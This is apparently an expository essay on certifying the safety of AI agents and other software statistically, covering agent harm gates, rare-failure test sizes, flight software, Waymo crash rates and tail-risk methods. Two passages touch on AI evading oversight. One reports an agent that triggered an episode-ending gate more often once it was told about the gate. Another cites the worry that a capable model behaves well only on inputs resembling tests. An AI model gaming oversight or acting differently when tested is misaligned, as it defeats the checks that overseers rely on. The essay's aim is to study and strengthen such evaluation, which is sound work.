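For gate 2, harm occurred in 387 of the episodes without a refusal. Another 92 episodes had their first refusal at the last step, when the agent could do nothing more, and 23 of those were already harmful. The reruns added 730 harmful episodes, for a total of 1,140 out of 7,200.

Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a gate if, using 95% bounds, the upper limit on its harm rate was at most 0.25 and the lower limit on its success rate was at least 0.37. Gate 2 passed, with Clopper-Pearson limits of 0.1658 for harm and 0.3889 for success, and gate 1 failed. The live tests led to the same decisions, but the log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. The reruns took 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live, not counting the calls needed for the original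 log.

The certificate assumes that episodes are independent, that nothing else about the system changes, that the agent has no information about the new gate, and that a rerun from a saved state behaves like a live episode. The last assumption did not hold exactly, since live harm was 0.001 to 0.008 higher than rerun harm in all four comparisons. The framework can allow for such a difference. If restoring a state can change the probability of any outcome by up to 0.05, both of gate 2's bounds get worse by about 0.02. The harm bound rises to 0.19, which is still low enough, but the success bound falls to 0.369, just below the required 0.37, so gate 2 no longer passes.

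The assumption about the agent's knowledge can fail more seriously. When the researchers told the agent about a gate that ends episodes, it triggered the gate in 181 of 400 episodes, about 7 percentage points more often than an uninformed agent. For such gates, the result also depends on the value declared for a stop. In one log, the estimated harm rate was 0.039 assuming stopped episodes caused no later harm, but about 0.10 assuming each episode stopped before any harm had a 16% chance of causing harm afterwards.

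A missing field in the log can weaken a certificate as much as a small sample can. From 300 episodes with the time of each harm recorded, Zhao and colleagues certified a harm rate of at most 0.064 for a gate that ends episodes. Without those times, the lowest bound they could certify was 0.159, because a harm might have occurred before the gate ended the episode, and more episodes would not resolve that uncertainty.

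These certificates cover a narrow population. The episodes came from 257 tasks, the agents were not trying to evade oversight, and harm meant whatever an automatic checker flagged. The checker's text checks can miss some commands, although it also looks for changes to files. Replacing the model is harder to assess than replacing the gate. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so none of its losses could be determined from the old log. Certifying it would require new episodes or further assumptions.

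## How much testing rare, severe failures require

The gate that Zhao and colleagues approved for their command-line agent had a certified harm rate of up to 16.6% per episode. That may be tolerable when harm means breaking a rule inside an isolated computer, but not when it means a death. For severe failures the target has to be a tiny fraction of $B$, and the number of cases follows from the zero-failure formula. To certify an expected loss of at most $t$, a tester who observes no loss needs about

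$$n \approx \frac{B\ln(1/\delta)}{t}$$

cases. If the sample contains a loss of $B$, the tester needs more:

| Target at 95% confidence | No loss | One loss of $B$ | Two losses of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B/100$ | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| $B/10{,}000$ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| $B/1{,}000{,}000$ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to score 3 million answers. Lowering the target a hundredfold multiplies the number of cases by 100, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies it by only 4.6.

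The system also has to be much better than the target to pass. If it causes a loss of $B$ in exactly one case out of 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of causing no such loss in 30,000 cases. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about one in 284,000, 28 times lower than the rate the test certifies.

### Flight software

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft control software long before machine learning. A common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per $10^9$ hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

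In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated the testing time for a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in $10^{10}$ hours on average. The average wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Certifying the system at 95% confidence takes three times as long, even if no failures occur.

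Fixing the bugs found in testing should make the final version of a program better than its test record, but progress slows down. Butler and Finelli examined data from six programs whose failure rates fell roughly exponentially as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programmers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and earlier test results give no upper bound on how severe that fault is.

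Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions and let each check the other. But the versions can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on 1% of the hard inputs and on no others, so each fails on one input in 100,000 overall. If their failures are independent among the hard inputs, both fail together on one input in 10 million. That is a thousand times as often as the one in 10 billion expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. A language model and a second model that checks its answers may also fail on the same inputs, especially if both learned from similar data.

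Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini start with a Bayesian observer who knows essentially nothing about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the system survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

An even chance of surviving $10^9$ hours therefore requires $10^9$ hours of testing. An engineer who will test for only 1,000 hours, and wants an even chance of surviving $10^6$ hours, must believe before the test that the system already has roughly that chance. A developer's good record only weakly supports such a belief. If ten earlier products all met their requirements, a similar formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh will too.

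Fast simulation can shorten testing when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input per day and a tester can check ten per second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Flight control needs at least ten inputs per second, so testing at that rate saves no time, but a system that makes a few important decisions a day might benefit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the outputs is correct.

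A developer can also release a system gradually. Let $u$ be the probability that $n$ test cases contain no failure. The probability that the test contains no failure but at least one of the next $n/10$ cases does is $u - u^{1.1}$, which is at most 3.5% whatever the failure rate. For the next $n$ cases, the maximum is 25%. A developer who expands use by a tenth at a time therefore runs a small risk at each step, but the risks add up over many steps, and even one failure may be unacceptable.

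### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the US caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes by test driving before release.

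Ten years later, Waymo, the largest operator, has nearly reached the 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo accumulated these miles while running a ride-hailing service, so most of the evidence came after release, as Kalra and Paddock's conclusion implied it must.

The miles included a fatal crash in January 2025. A Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco, with another car stopped behind it, when the collision occurred. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless vehicle and says it was not Waymo's fault. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724* (2025), gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.

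In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right. A second vehicle then hit the rider and drove away, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* lists the Waymo's speed as 8 mph.

A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the areas and dates that the mileage count covers. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

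The limits below depend on which events are counted. They assume that the two deaths in the counted areas are the only ones and that the published accounts of them are correct. The number of serious crashes is calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Event | Number in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash caused by a Waymo | 0 | 1.10 |
| Fatal crash involving a Waymo | 2 | 2.32 |
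| Crash involving a Waymo with a serious injury or death | 3 | 2.86 |

The limit in the top row is just above the human rate of 1.09, but the comparison would favor Waymo, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. The limit in the middle row is about twice the human rate, but this comparison isn't exact either. The human rate counts deaths, while the limit counts vehicles in fatal crashes, and a crash between two cars involves two vehicles. National figures also include freeways and country roads. The mileage so far therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

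The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries because serious-injury crashes are far more common than deaths. At human rates, the same distance would have produced about 58 serious-injury crashes but only about three deaths. The benchmark Waymo uses for human drivers on comparable streets is 21 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo's certified rate is about 13% of the human one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

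All these limits assume that the miles are draws from one system under fixed conditions. But Waymo evaluates each software release separately before approving it, and in October it announced that a new version of one of its vehicles would soon carry passengers in three cities (Waymo, 2026). If a release has driven 10 million miles without a fatal crash, its own record certifies a rate of at most 30 per 100 million miles. To count earlier releases' miles too, the company has to argue that none of the changes since then made fatal crashes more likely. This is often plausible, since developers make changes to improve the system, but Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad fixes applies.

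Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Even a hundred million miles driven under these conditions provide little evidence about crashes at 65 mph and none about crashes on ice. Among the cities covered, the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the fleet's loss distribution changes whenever its mix of cities changes. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, which makes the comparison of past crashes fairer but does not predict the crash rate in a new city.

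### Searching where failures are likely

A tester who knows which cases are dangerous can test those more often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tried this on two kinds of simulated agent. One kind drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. The median of the five humanoid agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 training episodes. A random test as long as the training would have had a 6.5% chance of containing no fall.

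So few failures provide almost no data for training a program to predict them, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on records from earlier in the agents' training, when the agents failed more often. The network predicts the probability $f(x)$ of failure from a starting condition $x$, such as the shape of the track.

To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from a new distribution

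$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the ordinary one, and gave each failure a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. The square root minimises the variance if $f$ is accurate. If it isn't, the weights still make the estimate correct on average, provided that $f$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
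| To find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, reweighted testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The search results are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of 3 in 95% of trials. These are large reductions in testing when the goal is to find failures so that a developer can fix them.

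They do not carry over to a certificate when the test finds no failures. For any $s$ below $1-\delta^{1/n}$, there is a region of highest weights that the reweighted test hits with probability $s$. The weights average 1 over the test, so this region has probability at least $s$ in ordinary use. An agent that always fails in this region and never fails elsewhere passes the test with probability above $\delta$. A valid method must therefore report at least $s$, as it would after ordinary random testing.

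To test fewer cases, the tester has to assume something about where failures occur. Suppose a screening tool flags 1% of the company's customer questions as risky, and 3,000 flagged questions produce no failure. The company can certify that at most 0.1% of flagged questions fail, so they contribute at most one failure per 100,000 questions overall. Random testing would need 300,000 questions to certify that rate. But 3,000 unflagged questions tested without a failure would still allow about a hundred times as many failures from unflagged questions, so the company needs fewer tests only if it assumes that the tool flags nearly all the questions that would fail.

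Uesato and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the final agent fails in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed. They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier agents' failures. To check their estimates, they ran 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, which was possible because they used a simulator. A tester who could run that many episodes in practice wouldn't need the method.

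### Estimates from inside the model

Searching for bad inputs and training the model on them has since become a standard way to reduce risk in language models. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such a search can miss inputs that users later find, and that a capable model might behave well on any input that looks like a test. The center proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one.

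One version starts with a distribution of inputs and follows it through the network. At each layer it approximates the distribution of the internal values by a multivariate normal distribution with matching means and covariances, then calculates how the next layer transforms it. The last layer belongs to a detector that classifies the model's action as catastrophic or not, so the calculation gives a probability of catastrophe.

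This approach is appealing because a probability far too small to measure by sampling can still be possible to calculate. In the center's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active together. If each is active in 1% of cases, and they are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. But if the features form two independent groups of ten, and all the features in a group always switch on together, the probability is $10^{-4}$. As with separately written software, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, and sampling can't check that assumption at the very low probabilities that matter.

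The method replaces test cases with a model of how the network's internal values vary together, and this model has to be accurate in the tail. The method also needs a reliable detector of catastrophes, which the center says it does not know how to build. In the center's reported experiments, the method had not beaten estimates based on reweighted sampling. It is still a research direction, but an important one, because it could in principle reveal a hidden trigger that no test of outputs would find.

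### Bounds from competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action before a system takes it. The method keeps a list of theories about how the world works, each with a prediction of harm, and updates their probabilities as data arrive. It then judges the action by whichever still-credible theory predicts the most harm.

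When theories are ranked by their current probability, a theory is in the credible set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If the true theory has prior probability $P^*$ and $\alpha < \delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it stays in the set at all times, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability that any theory in the set predicts. This holds even if the observations depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for i.i.d. data, but its guarantee holds only after some number of observations that the theorem doesn't specify.

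Whether this saves data depends on the theories. Suppose there are only two, equally likely at first, where the first predicts no harm and the second predicts harm in one case out of 10,000. With $\delta = 0.05$, the second theory leaves the credible set after about 36,600 harmless cases, more than the 30,000 from the zero-failure formula.

Now suppose the theories also make different predictions about something common and harmless. The safe theory predicts that customers ask a follow-up question 40% of the time, and the dangerous one predicts 50%. If the safe theory is true, about 180 cases are typically enough to rule out the dangerous one. The tester can then rule out the rare harm without waiting for it to occur. But this conclusion is only as reliable as the link between follow-up questions and harm, which comes from the theories. Instead of relying on a larger sample, the tester assumes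 that one theory on the list is true and had a known minimum probability from the start.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and an excessive reward causes an explosion. The method considered 1,024 theories, including the true one. With a low $\alpha$, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a high $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Nobody yet knows how to write the list of theories for a real AI system or calculate their probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems.

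### The certificate as one premise

Engineers present the full argument that a system is safe enough as a safety case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. A certificate can supply one premise of this argument. Suppose the company tests 30,000 answers, observes no loss, and certifies an expected loss of at most $0.0001B$. The safety case also needs evidence for four other premises:

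| Other premise | Possible evidence | Example of an error | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss exceeds $B$ | Contract, physical limit | The largest loss is $10B$ | $0.0010B$ |
| Test cases represent use | Random draws from real traffic | The distributions differ by 0.001 | $0.0011B$ |
| The scores are right | Human checks of random answers | The scorer misses half of all failures | $0.0002B$ |
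| The system has not changed | Version records, new tests | An update fails in one extra case per 1,000 | $0.0011B$ |

Three of these errors make the bound at least ten times as large, and a bigger sample would not reveal them. An error of 0.001 in the sampling hardly matters for a target of $B/20$, but it is too large for a target of $B/10{,}000$. A stricter target therefore requires a larger share of the work to go into establishing the other premises.

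Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim and should treat their confidence in it formally. A short calculation shows why this matters for severe failures. Suppose a regulator has weighed all the evidence and is 99% sure that the expected loss is at most $t$, but can't rule out a loss of $B$ in every case if that is wrong. The loss the regulator should expect is then as high as

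$$0.99\,t + 0.01\,B.$$

With $t = B/1{,}000{,}000$, this is about $B/100$. The 3 million test cases behind $t$ have almost no effect on the result, because nearly all of it comes from the remaining 1% of doubt. This is the worst case. A regulator with evidence that even a faulty system would rarely fail could replace $B$ in the second term with a smaller number.

Existing safety practice mostly relies on other evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Before deployment, Waymo claims in a safety case that a release is safe enough, and it later uses the crash record to check whether its process works. Littlewood and Strigini criticised DO-178B, the aviation software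 standard of the time. In their paraphrase, it required a very low failure probability but accepted an insufficient method of certification because nobody could prove that the requirement had been met.

Littlewood and Strigini also regret that the industry collected so little evidence about its own methods, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Such records could give a regulator a reason to be more than 99% sure. When there are no such records and the evidence can't show that a system meets its target, they see three choices. The owner can deploy the system with limited confidence, keep it out of use, or accept a weaker target, at least at first. They would openly treat accepting a weaker target as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.
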